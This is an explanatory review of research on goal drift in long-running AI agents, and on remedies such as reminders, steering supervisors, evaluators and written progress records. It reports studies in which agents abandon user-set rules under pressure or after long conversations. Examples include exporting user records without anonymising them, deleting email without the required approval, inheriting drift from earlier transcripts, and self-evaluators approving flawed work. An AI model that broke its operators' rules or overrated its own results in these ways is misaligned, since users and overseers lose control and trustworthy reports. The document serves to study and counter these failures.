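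GPT-5-mini, which had kept to its goal throughout the fund simulation, followed this rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had few violations in either direction in this test, but in another it broke its rule after comments about privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 erred in the opposite direction, breaking its rule under pressure by exporting user records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents give up a rule more easily when it conflicts with values they acquired in training.

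It is debatable how much of this is drift. The harshest comments in the code were orders, such as a notice from the legal department forbidding what the rule required. An agent in that position must choose between two apparent authorities, and many employers would want it to choose security. The comments also accumulated as the requests went on, so the rising violation rate may reflect the amount of pressure more than the length of the run.

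Still, the experiment is relevant to research agents because the pressure came from files the agent read while working, which can happen without anyone intending it. In the warm-up study, the training code might include a comment that results are meaningless unless the learning rate has been tuned first. An agent that acted on it could end up optimising its models instead of comparing warm-up lengths.

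### Long runs without any pressure

In most research projects, nobody tries to talk the agent out of its goal. The best recent measurements under such conditions come from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents built 3D browser games from written specifications. The runs averaged about 1,000 model calls and went through several compactions. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of the logs and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task. It judged that 100% of the sampled actions did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3.

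On the largest games, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of a run, at 84.5%, and higher later, the opposite of drift. Most of its violations concerned how it should work, such as starting to code when it was supposed only to plan. Excluding those violations raises its overall score to 99.3%.

The agents did move away from their plans. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. But nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, usually by covering additions approved after the agent had written the plan. A measure that compared the agent's actions only with its first plan would have counted this work as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem, with several proposed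 measures but no standard one.

Agents lose track of rules more easily than goals. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user sets a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, then talks to the agent about harmless things for a while before returning to the original task. They wrote 103 scenarios and ran each in four versions, with a short or long conversation in between and with or without a reminder of the rule.

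After a long conversation without a reminder, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three versions. Four other large models from 2026 broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs in the long version without a reminder. GPT-5.5 was probably able to follow the rule, because in 11.5% of matched pairs it completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it.

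These results seem to conflict with Arike and colleagues' finding that distance from the prompt matters little. The filler may explain the difference, because real conversation gives the model other things to attend to, while one token repeated thousands of times is easy to ignore. The two experiments also tested different kinds of instruction. An agent needs its goal at every step, but a rule about deletion only when it is about to delete something.

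Small risks of breaking a rule add up over a long run, as errors do. Shen and colleagues prove that if the risk is at least *ε* at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, even when the opportunities are not independent. But if the risk shrinks quickly enough, the agent might never break the rule.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often compaction removes rules. Agents rebuilding an existing program were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions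 of what to build.

The agent kept its goal, partly because it could work out from its own files what it was building. When the researchers forced compaction earlier and more often, task scores barely changed for the two models with the largest context windows, so a user who looked only at the finished product would not notice the missing rules. The warm-up study has the same weakness, because the agent could tell from almost any project file that it is studying warm-up, but possibly not from any of them that it should leave the test data alone.

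A full context window does not seem to trigger every breakdown, however. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered, but these breakdowns did not clearly correlate with the window filling up.

### When one part of the task takes over

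An agent can also drift when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the whole task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the typical form of goal drift. In its example, an agent has to identify an actress from a film and then find out something else about her. The first search gives her name, but the agent searches for the same film three more times instead of moving on. In a team, an agent that checks answers may keep rejecting correct ones because it is looking for certainty, and the resulting revisions can turn a success into a failure.

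In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six agents 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which contained enough to derive the answer, so the researchers could check what each search contributed. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new relevant documents.

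More searching was not associated with better answers. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. Agents found most of the useful documents early. The researchers estimated that stopping every run after 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming the agents would have given the same answers when stopped.

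Some of this comes from poor search queries rather than drift. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and in 48% to 64% of the failed runs the agent never found a document containing the answer. Liu and Zhu describe the continued searching in these runs as rational, since an agent that lacks the answer has good reason to keep looking. Stopping sooner would not have improved its results.

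Searches made after the agent had found a document with the answer are a better measure of subgoal dominance. Between 57.9% and 74.0% of these added nothing new. That range is still an upper limit, because the agent doesn't know which documents the annotators marked and may sensibly search again to check. But extra searches can use up the context an agent needs to finish. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context had overflowed, and in many of those runs it had already found what it needed.

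The goal-retention scores from the game-building runs would probably miss this kind of failure, because a fourth search about the right film does serve the task when judged alone. Kimi K3 may be an example. Each of its checks was on task, but together they did too little to make the game good to play. It spent 63.5% of its debugging effort on type checks and isolated tests that never displayed the game, whereas GPT-6 Astra mostly built and ran its games. The two did equally well on the functional tests, but players much preferred GPT-6 Astra's games in blind comparisons.

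### Weighing the causes

Imitation has the strongest experimental support as a cause of goal drift in the strict sense. The same models that kept to their goal for 30 steps abandoned it when they continued a transcript in which the agent was already drifting. But those runs also kept up the pressure, so they show the combined effect of imitation and pressure. Pressure alone was enough to make 2024 models drift. In newer models, it seems to cause drift only when combined with a history of drift or with values the model already holds.

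Unclear instructions make the other causes of drift worse by leaving room for an agent to reinterpret its goal under pressure, as the weak prompts did in the fund simulation. Among the models that Menon and colleagues tested, though, only GPT-5-mini benefited much from a clearer prompt. Clarifying the prompt is still worthwhile because it adds only a sentence or two.

For a research agent working alone with a current model, subgoal dominance and forgotten rules are probably the more common problems. Both occur even when the goal is clear and the agent is under no pressure, and they are hard to notice because the agent is still working on the right project. If the agent in the warm-up study goes wrong, it will most likely still deliver a paper about warm-up, but it may have spent half its time on one crashing configuration or chosen its analysis after looking at the test data.

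The findings on imitation matter more for a team. If the experimenter in a role pipeline has started tuning for the lowest error and passes its full transcript to the analyst, the analyst receives many examples of that behaviour along with the results. Using a stronger model as the analyst may not be enough to prevent drift, because several models in the takeover test inherited it from a much weaker one. For this reason, Menon and colleagues advise developers who use several agents on a long task to monitor the agents' contexts closely. An inherited transcript can also help. GPT-4o mini did better after a good start by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the transcript's quality matters as well as its length.

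An agent may be less likely to inherit drift if it receives the transcript as a document about someone else's work. In the takeover test, the earlier turns appeared in the context as the model's own, which probably made them easier to imitate. Handing over only the original objective and the results should reduce the risk further, although neither experiment on inherited drift tested this. A shorter handoff would not undo what the earlier agent has already done. If the experimenter trained the last six configurations only once, the analyst will have only one result for each, even if it never sees the experimenter's transcript.

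## Does repeating the objective keep an agent on course?

The simplest remedy for prompt drift is re-injection, which means inserting the original objective or instructions into the context again during a run. If compaction has removed a rule, re-injection helps because the agent cannot follow a rule that is no longer in its context. If the rule is still there but the agent overlooks it, another copy adds no information and can only make the rule more prominent. Most experiments test the second case, and most of those measure how a model responds in conversation rather than how well it completes tasks.

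### Forms of re-injection

Re-injection varies in who writes the text, where it goes and when it appears.

| Form | Who writes the text | Where it goes | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim goal | The user, at the start of the run; the harness copies it | End of the context | At chosen points, such as after a compaction |
| Recited to-do list | The agent | End of the context | Whenever the agent updates the list |
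| Fixed-interval reminder | The developer, before the run | End of the context | Every so many turns |
| Event-triggered reminder | The developer writes a template and the harness fills in the details | Just before the next model call | When the harness detects a particular situation |

A harness can combine these, for example by inserting the verbatim goal every 30 turns.

An agent that writes its own reminders, a practice called recitation, may repeat a goal it has already distorted, whereas the user's original words stay the same however far the agent drifts. If the agent in the warm-up study has begun tuning its models for the lowest error, its to-do list will probably contain more tuning. To-do lists also suit tasks better than prohibitions. The agent can tick off "train configuration 12", but it can never tick off "don't look at the test data", so it may leave that rule off the list.

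### Why reminders go at the end

A harness could also keep the objective prominent by editing the opening prompt as the work progresses, but this takes a lot of extra computation. A model's calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse its earlier work only up to the first changed word and has to process everything after it again.

In *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Lessons from Building Manus*, Ji (2025), who works on the general-purpose agent Manus, considers the share of text that the server can reuse the most important measure for an agent in production. At the time, Claude Sonnet's input price was $0.30 per million tokens for stored text and $3 for new text. Ji gives the example of developers who reduce this reuse by putting the current time, precise to the second, at the top of the prompt.

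At those prices, reading the 5.45 million tokens in the earlier example of a growing context costs about $1.92 over 100 turns if the harness only appends text, and $16.35 if it changes the first line at every turn. A 100-token reminder at the end costs 0.03 cents when the model first reads it and a tenth of that at each later turn. The harness can delete the reminder after the agent's next reply at little extra cost, because the server then has to reprocess only that reply.

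A reminder may also work best at the end of the context. Ding and colleagues reminded four Claude models that they were AI assistants without personal preferences. The reminder restored the usual assistant manner more fully when it was in a recent user message than when it was in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the user-message version also included a formatting example. But the result is consistent with the goal-reversal test of Menon and colleagues, in which some models kept doing what they had done in recent turns despite a new goal in the system prompt.

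### The to-do list that Manus dropped

Manus, a well-known case of recitation, took about 50 tool calls to complete a typical task in July 2025. On complex tasks, it created a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it worked, ticking off finished items. Each rewrite put the plan back at the end of the context. Ji argued that this kept the plan within the model's recent attention and made the agent less likely to lose track of its goal, but gave no measurements.

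By December, Manus had abandoned the practice. According to Schmid, reporting on a webinar by Ji, constant rewriting had used about 30% of the tokens in earlier versions. Manus now has a separate planner subagent that returns a structured plan, which the harness inserts into the main agent's context only when needed.

The change was made because regenerating the whole list at every update used too many tokens, so it is not evidence that recitation failed to keep the agent on course. There is no evidence that it succeeded either, because neither Ji nor Schmid compares runs with and without the list. In the warm-up study, rewriting a 300-token list at each of the 350 turns would add 105,000 tokens. Having the harness insert a 100-token statement of the objective every 25 turns would add 1,400.

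### When to remind

Another option is to remind the agent only when it seems about to go wrong. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this approach in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Bui noticed that an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first, then quietly stop after about 20 tool calls. Repeating all the instructions every few turns would have wasted tokens on rules that didn't apply at that moment.

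Instead, OpenDev's harness checks for eight situations between a tool call and the next model call. For example, the agent may have read five or more files in a row, given up after a failed tool call, retried an action that the user had refused, or declared the task finished while its to-do list still had open items. In the last case, the harness adds a short message listing the unfinished items, and the agent goes back to work. The harness sends this as a user message because, in early experiments, agents complied noticeably less with the same kind of reminder as a system message.

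Bui also limits how often each reminder can appear. The one about unfinished items can appear twice and the one about recovering from errors three times, while several others can appear only once. If the agent still doesn't respond, the harness stops reminding it and lets the agent's decision stand. Before these limits, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

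Bui reports that the reminders resolved these failures but gives no figures. The reminders also depend on the developer foreseeing the problem. None of the eight checks would detect the agent in the warm-up study opening the held-out test data. A developer could add a check for that file, but blocking access to it would be safer.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of reminders separately from their content. A model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day, with 14 messages from each side. After every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms on a standard questionnaire, up to a maximum of 54 points. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student gradually stopped behaving as described. The experiment covered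 1,200 conversations and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The reminders came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value. The table shows how much each kind slowed the decline, compared with no reminder, from the second rating onwards.

| Content of the reminder | Fixed timing | Triggered by drift |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the student | 35% | 38% |
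| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| New instruction correcting the observed deviation | Not tested | 87% |

Triggering the reminders instead of sending them on a fixed schedule made no significant difference overall. With the two fixed texts, triggering produced a median of four or five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that this kind of trigger can act only once the drift is large, whereas a fixed schedule can act earlier. They limit their conclusion to the trigger they tested, and a more selective one might do better.

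This result is compatible with Bui's experience. OpenDev's triggers determine both when a reminder appears and what it refers to, so its reminders may work because they are specific.

### What the reminder should say

The last row of the table also suggests that specific content helps. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its starting profile, symptom by symptom, then wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. The 87% figure probably overstates how well this method works, because the correcting model saw scores from the same questionnaire used to measure the result. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory. Repeating the full description also worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was no longer significant when they analysed the severe and moderate versions of the student separately.

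Ding and colleagues tested the effect of content, again using copies of real agent transcripts, the ContextEcho sessions. This time, they inserted a short exchange into each copy, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 about its tastes and experiences as a programmer, either immediately or up to about 100 messages later.

In one version, a user message restated the session's original goal word for word and asked the model to keep working towards it, and a scripted reply said "Understood." In another, about 78 tokens long, the user told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, then asked for a one-line command with no introduction and received one. After this second exchange, the answers stayed near the top of the scale. After the restated goal, they faded towards the answers the model gave with no reminder. Repeating the exchanges every 30 messages made little difference.

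This was not a fair test of whether restating the goal keeps an agent on course. The questions measured register, and the researchers did not check whether the sessions made better progress. A goal such as repairing a payment system has no bearing on whether the model claims to have a favourite programming language, while the more successful exchange almost determines the answer.

A further comparison on ten sessions measured how much of the effect came from the wording. It used placebos that had the same structure as the successful exchange but were about unrelated topics.

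| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| The instruction at the start of the session and again just before the question | 2.99 |
| The instruction with a demonstration, once | 2.91 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

Giving the instruction twice worked as well as adding a demonstration, although the second copy always came right before the question. The placebos also raised the score, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. An exchange about converting kilometres to metres contains nothing about how an assistant should behave, so part of the benefit must come from the interruption itself. The model may be imitating the few short, businesslike turns at the end of the context rather than the earlier ones. A study that compares a reminder only with no reminder will therefore overstate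 how much the reminder's wording helps.

The absolute size of the average drift over the whole collection is uncertain because the judges disagreed. The main judge put it at 0.165 points, but it was indistinguishable from zero when a Claude judge and a GPT judge were combined. Drift changed by only 0.03 points on average across the collection's 169 compactions.

In another test, Ding and colleagues avoided the need for judges by asking the model for output in four strict formats, such as a table with an exact header, and checking it with ordinary software. Without a reminder, 82.1% of the answers passed. Immediately after the exchange about being an assistant, 95.0% passed, but 97.1% passed after the placebo about unit conversions. The benefit is modest, since most of the failures without a reminder were correct answers with unwanted formatting marks around them, but the test does measure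 whether the model did what the user asked.

### How long a reminder lasts

The benefit in the format test did not last. When the researchers asked for the output about 100 messages after the exchange, the pass rate had fallen to 85.4% for the assistant reminder and 81.7% for the placebo, close to the rate with no reminder. The same assistant reminder still worked on the questions about the model's tastes over a similar distance, so how long a reminder helps may depend on the behaviour being tested.

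The effect was even shorter in the student conversations of Leins and colleagues, where each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. With reminders on a fixed schedule, the symptom score barely changed between two ratings if a reminder came between them. It fell by an average of about five points if none did, though that average includes the steep drop at the beginning, before any reminder was due.

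*DIAL* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between giving an instruction once and repeating it at every turn. It asked a model with 9 billion parameters to express a particular concept in its answers during conversations of ten requests, and two judge models rated how well each answer did so, from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 in the first answer to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. The tenth answer scored 0.16 with no instruction and 1.27 with the instruction in every message.

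That is a large benefit from repetition, but forgetting may not explain all of it. The single instruction came with the first request, and the model could have understood it as applying only to that request. The sudden drop at the second answer fits this explanation better than it fits a gradual loss of attention. An agent might follow an objective for longer without repetition if the objective clearly covers the whole run. The model is also small and dates from 2024.

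*Drift No More?*, by Dongre and colleagues, measured drift in long conversations by comparing a model's outputs with those of a reference that stays consistent with the goal. The difference leveled off instead of growing indefinitely, and reminders of the goal at fixed turns reliably reduced it.

In a simple model of how drift could level off, each turn adds an amount *a* of drift and corrects a share *b* of what has already built up. If *d*ₜ is the drift at turn *t*, then *d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *b*)*d*ₜ + *a*, and the drift settles at *a*/*b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, it settles at 20. A single reminder that halves the drift helps only temporarily, because *a* and *b* stay the same and the drift climbs back to 20. Repeating the reminder every ten turns keeps the drift between about 8 and 16, and repeating it every two turns keeps it between about 3 and 6. In this model, reminders reduce drift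 without eliminating it, and they have to continue for as long as the run does.

The student's behaviour was still changing at the end of the 28 messages. Leins and colleagues suggest that in a conversation about a task, the other party's requests may keep bringing up the goal, while the friend in their scenario never mentioned how the student was supposed to behave. A research agent keeps seeing its goal in its files, but not necessarily its rules, so the rules need repeating more than the goal does.

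### Training a model to act as if reminded

Reminders during a run take up context and need a harness to supply them. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to make reminders unnecessary by training small coding models to behave as if they had been reminded. They first trained the models on 8,000 successful runs by coding agents, then on 2,000 examples of how to follow reminders.

In the final stage, the model attempts programming tasks without any reminders. If an attempt succeeds, the model learns to repeat what it did. If it fails, an automated process works out what the model overlooked and writes reminders about it. A copy of the model then reads the failed attempt with these reminders inserted. For every token, the copy calculates how likely it would have been to write that token or another one. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model learns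 to choose as if it had seen the reminders.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved on three software benchmarks, with no reminders during the test.

| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Successful runs, then following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
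| All three stages | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The final stage contributed 6.3 of the 11.3 points the smaller model gained. The model also learns from its own successes in this stage, which may account for part of the gain, so the share due to the reminders is unknown.

Luo and colleagues also gave reminders to the untrained smaller model during runs of up to 200 turns, which raised its average from 36.6% to 39.2%. This is one of the few measurements of how reminders affect an agent's results. The gain was small partly because the model often ignored the reminders. After a reminder, it corrected or avoided the error only 45.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% after training on how to follow reminders. A larger model would probably follow them more often, but it might also make fewer of these errors in the first place.

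These reminders, however, responded to specific events rather than repeating the objective. For instance, one told the agent to retry a failed edit with a longer piece of surrounding code. Such advice can help an agent that has never lost track of its goal. The results support specific corrections, as do Bui's reminders and the student conversations, but they don't show that restating the goal would have the same effect.

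*DIAL* has the same aim but leaves the model unchanged. It adds a small component that adjusts the model's internal state at every token according to the instruction. When the instruction was given once, the concept score in the tenth answer was 0.69 with this component and 0.20 with ordinary prompting. Using the component and repeating the instruction in every message gave the best score, 1.62. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so someone using a commercial model through its public interface cannot apply them.

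### The missing experiment on long research runs

None of these studies tested whether repeating the original objective improves a long research run. The closest evidence about rules comes from the GHOST study by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in which a reminder prevented most of GPT-5.5's rule violations after a long conversation. This strongly supports reminding an agent of a rule before it matters, but the study used conversation rather than research work and had no placebo reminder to show how much of the benefit came from the reminder's content.

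Repeating the goal may add little, since a strong goal prompt already keeps most current models on course when they start from a clean context. Re-injecting instructions can help more after a compaction has dropped a rule, or when an agent inherits a transcript from one that has drifted. In the takeover test, though, several models ignored the original goal while it was still in the prompt, so another copy might not have been enough.

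The missing experiment would run the same agent on the same multi-phase research task many times, with each run long enough for several compactions. Some runs would have no reminder, some would repeat the goal at fixed intervals, some would repeat the goal and its rules, and some would receive a placebo of the same length at the same points. The researchers would record whether each run answered the original question, how good the work was, how many tokens it used and which rules the agent broke. They would also need to record whether each broken rule was still in the context at the time, because a reminder can either restore a lost rule or draw attention to one that is still there.

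Rule violations would be much easier to study than overall success. In the GHOST study, violations fell from 12% to 1%. An experiment would need about 75 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large at the usual 5% significance level. With four conditions and 350 turns per run, that makes 105,000 turns. Reminders raised the untrained coding model's success rate from 36.6% to 39.2%, and detecting a gain of that size would take more than 5,000 independent runs per condition.

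## What else keeps a long run on course?

A reminder repeats what the user has already said, so it does little for an agent that has lost its record of the work or wrongly believes it has finished. Other remedies are to plan the work in advance, check the result, correct the agent along the way, or keep the state of the work outside the agent's context. Most of the measured gains come from small models or short tasks, and each remedy adds a part that can go wrong.

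### Planning, checking and steering

Shen and colleagues, whose example of goal drift was an agent that kept searching for the same film, compared three ways of supervising a search agent. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and a slightly larger and stronger model supervised it. As a planner, the supervisor broke the question into parts before the first search, and the agent could see this plan throughout the run. As a checker, it read the finished answer and either accepted it or returned it with feedback, up to three times. As a steering agent, it followed the run and could send a short note at any point, which the search agent saw only for its next action.

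The researchers tested each kind of supervision before and after the same reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor learns from how well the supervised runs turn out. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Without supervision, the search agent averaged 42.7 over seven sets of questions. A language model also judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table shows the change from no supervision, in points.

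| Supervision | F1, untrained | F1, trained | Judged accuracy, untrained | Judged accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +1.0 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Checking | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Steering | +1.84 | +6.66 | +1.60 | +6.77 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that steering an agent during a run works better than planning before it or reviewing after it. For untrained supervisors, this depends on the measure, because the judge scored planning higher than steering. Only the trained steering agent was clearly ahead on both measures. With it, the search agent took 6.2 turns per question instead of 6.4, while an untrained planner raised this to 8.0 and an untrained checker to 7.8.

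### How the steering agent works

The steering agent has a fast path that decides whether to intervene and a slow path that writes the note. At every turn, the fast path reads the question and the history and judges, yes or no and without writing an explanation, whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. The software calculates a priority from the model's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no", *v* = *p*(yes)/(*p*(yes) + *p*(no)).

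A threshold *τ* determines how often the slow path runs. If the priority *v* has odds *o* = *v*/(1 − *v*) and the threshold has odds *c* = *τ*/(1 − *τ*), the steering agent intervenes with probability *o*/(*o* + *c*). For example, a priority of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 and a threshold of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so the probability is 4/13, or 31%. Lowering the threshold makes the agent intervene more often without retraining.

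When the slow path runs, the model reasons about what is going wrong or what the search agent has missed, then writes one to three sentences of advice. This takes about 1,800 tokens and 30 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the fast path. The supervisor writes an average of 0.93 notes per question, so supervision adds about half a minute per question. A long research run would need many more checks, and each would take longer because the supervisor has to read a longer history.

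Both paths learn from comparisons between alternative continuations of the same run. From a chosen point, the steering agent writes four different notes. The search agent then continues the run twice with each note and twice without one, and the training program averages the scores of each pair. Suppose the average is 0.5 without a note and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 with the four notes. The differences from 0.5 are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, and their average, 0.25, is the point's measured priority. The fast path learns to rank high-priority points above low-priority ones. The slow path learns to favour notes that score above the average of all five results, which is 0.54. The first two notes therefore become more likely and the other two less likely.

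The priority counts harmful notes as well as helpful ones, so the fast path learns where a note would make a difference, which isn't quite the same as detecting goal drift. The slow path is also prompted to name the exact search the agent should run next, which can help an agent that has kept to its goal but searches badly. When the steering agent intervened as often as possible, its gain rose to 17.11 points, but at that point the stronger model was probably directing much of the search. The study therefore supports having a trained agent closely supervise a weak one, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from correcting drift.

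The trained steering agent also raised the scores of three search agents it had not trained with (7 to 14 billion parameters) by 5.9 to 15.8 points. All of these are small models answering questions in about a dozen turns or fewer, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model that works for hundreds of turns.

### Steering a team

Shen and colleagues also added the steering agent to a team of five other agents. A planner divided the question between two searchers, a verifier reviewed their findings, and a summariser wrote the answer. The steering agent saw only the handoffs. It could let one through, attach a note for the recipient, or return it to the sender for another attempt.

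Without steering, the team averaged 42.5. An untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the average by 7.14 points and raised the number of agent turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1. When it intervened about a third as often, the average still fell by 1.04 points. A trained steering agent that intervened at every handoff raised the average by 5.34 points, and the team needed only 11.9 turns per question.

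Even then, the benefit was mostly confined to questions that require several linked facts. The score rose from 38.8 to 56.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of such questions, but fell by about 3 points on two of the three sets of simpler questions. A supervisor that can reject work has many chances to spoil a correct answer, and it can improve little on an easy question.

### Checkers that accept too much or too little

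A limit on rejections, like the one Shen and colleagues used, stops a checker from sending back correct answers indefinitely, though it can also let a bad answer through.

Anthropic had the opposite problem when it built a harness for writing whole applications. An agent asked to judge its own work tended to praise it, so the company gave the job to a separate evaluator. At first, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer checked its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

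Clear criteria also helped. Before each stage, the agent writing the code and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean, with 27 criteria for one level editor alone. The evaluator then operated the running application as a user would. In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness received the same one-sentence request for a program that makes simple video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's input, but the harness's game worked. According to a summary by the blogger yx-yan, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took 6 hours and cost $200.

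This was a single comparison, and the harness also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so it doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. Anthropic later found that the evaluator's value depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed it, and for those tasks it only added expense. It still caught serious omissions in harder work. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that the recording button changed state when pressed but did not record anything.

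A checker on a research project can use similarly concrete criteria. For the warm-up study, "does the log contain five seeds for each of the 18 configurations?" is a better question than "is this a sound experiment?" because the checker can answer it by counting. That leaves it little room to be lenient or to demand impossible certainty.

### Starting again from a written record

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that compaction alone was not enough for large programming projects and describes two common failures. In the first, an agent would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the previous one had been doing. In the second, which happened later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the program existed and conclude that the work was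 finished.

Anthropic's solution was to give each session a small part of the work and a written record of the rest. In the first session, an initialiser sets up a script that starts the program, a list of required features, a progress file and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the files with a description of each change. In each later session, the agent makes incremental progress, leaves the program working, and updates the record for the next session.

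A harness can combine such a record with a context reset, which starts the agent again with an empty context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because of what Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The model began to wrap up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was near its context limit. Resets fixed this where compaction didn't, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and depended on the record containing everything the next session needed.

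The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how a harness can become outdated, since its parts reflect assumptions about what a model can't do. Someone building a harness today should test whether the current model needs resets before adding them.

Resets may still help against goal drift, because they remove earlier turns that the agent might imitate. Anthropic introduced resets for other reasons and published no measurements of their effect on drift. If a drifting agent writes its new goal into the progress file, that goal carries over to the next session along with the facts.

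### What belongs in the record

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes in detail a project that ran for several days. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new version of a program that predicts the properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. An instruction file contained the goals and design decisions, and the harness kept it in the agent's context. A separate progress file, used like a laboratory notebook, listed the current status, completed tasks, accuracy figures and known limitations.

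The notebook also recorded failed approaches and why they failed, so that later sessions would not repeat them. One sample entry records that a numerical method did not work for a set of equations and lists its replacement. Similarly, according to walkinglabs, a course on harnesses, a new session has to reproduce test results if the previous one did not write them down.

A written record takes time to keep and can go out of date. In the warm-up study, the agent might note that it has trained configuration 13 five times, then discover that two of the runs crashed but not correct the note before its session ends. The next session would move on to configuration 14, and the final analysis would treat three results as five. A missing entry does less damage, because the agent would only repeat some work. A harness can guard against false entries by counting the result files instead of relying on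 the agent's notes.

Version control also helps. Mishra-Sharma told the agent to run the tests and then save its changes to Git after every meaningful piece of work. The agent could then recover an earlier version after a mistake, and Mishra-Sharma could follow its progress from a phone. But Git doesn't check whether the statements it stores are true, so it can only show when an error entered the record.

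The record can also become too large to be useful. According to a summary on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI's *Harness engineering* recommends giving an agent a map of the project instead of a huge manual, and keeping plans and decision logs in the repository where the agent can look them up. This keeps the context short, but the agent has to know when to consult them.

In the cosmology project, the agent could edit its own instruction file as it solved problems. This is useful for design decisions, which often have to change, but risky for the objective and rules. Keeping the objective and rules in a separate file that the agent can read but not edit would remove this risk with almost no extra work.

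### Tests as a fixed target

An agent needs a way to check whether it is finished without relying on its own opinion. For a copy of Anthropic's chat application, the initialiser listed more than 200 features, with steps for testing each, and marked them all as failing. Agents in later sessions could then see how much remained. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic staff said they stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it. JR Academy's account of the method adds that agents may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and may not edit or remove the tests.

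Anthropic used this approach, with tests, progress tracking and an automatic loop, to have agents write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents took roughly 2,000 sessions, and their compiler could compile the Linux kernel. A compiler suits this approach unusually well because a test can show whether the translated program runs correctly.

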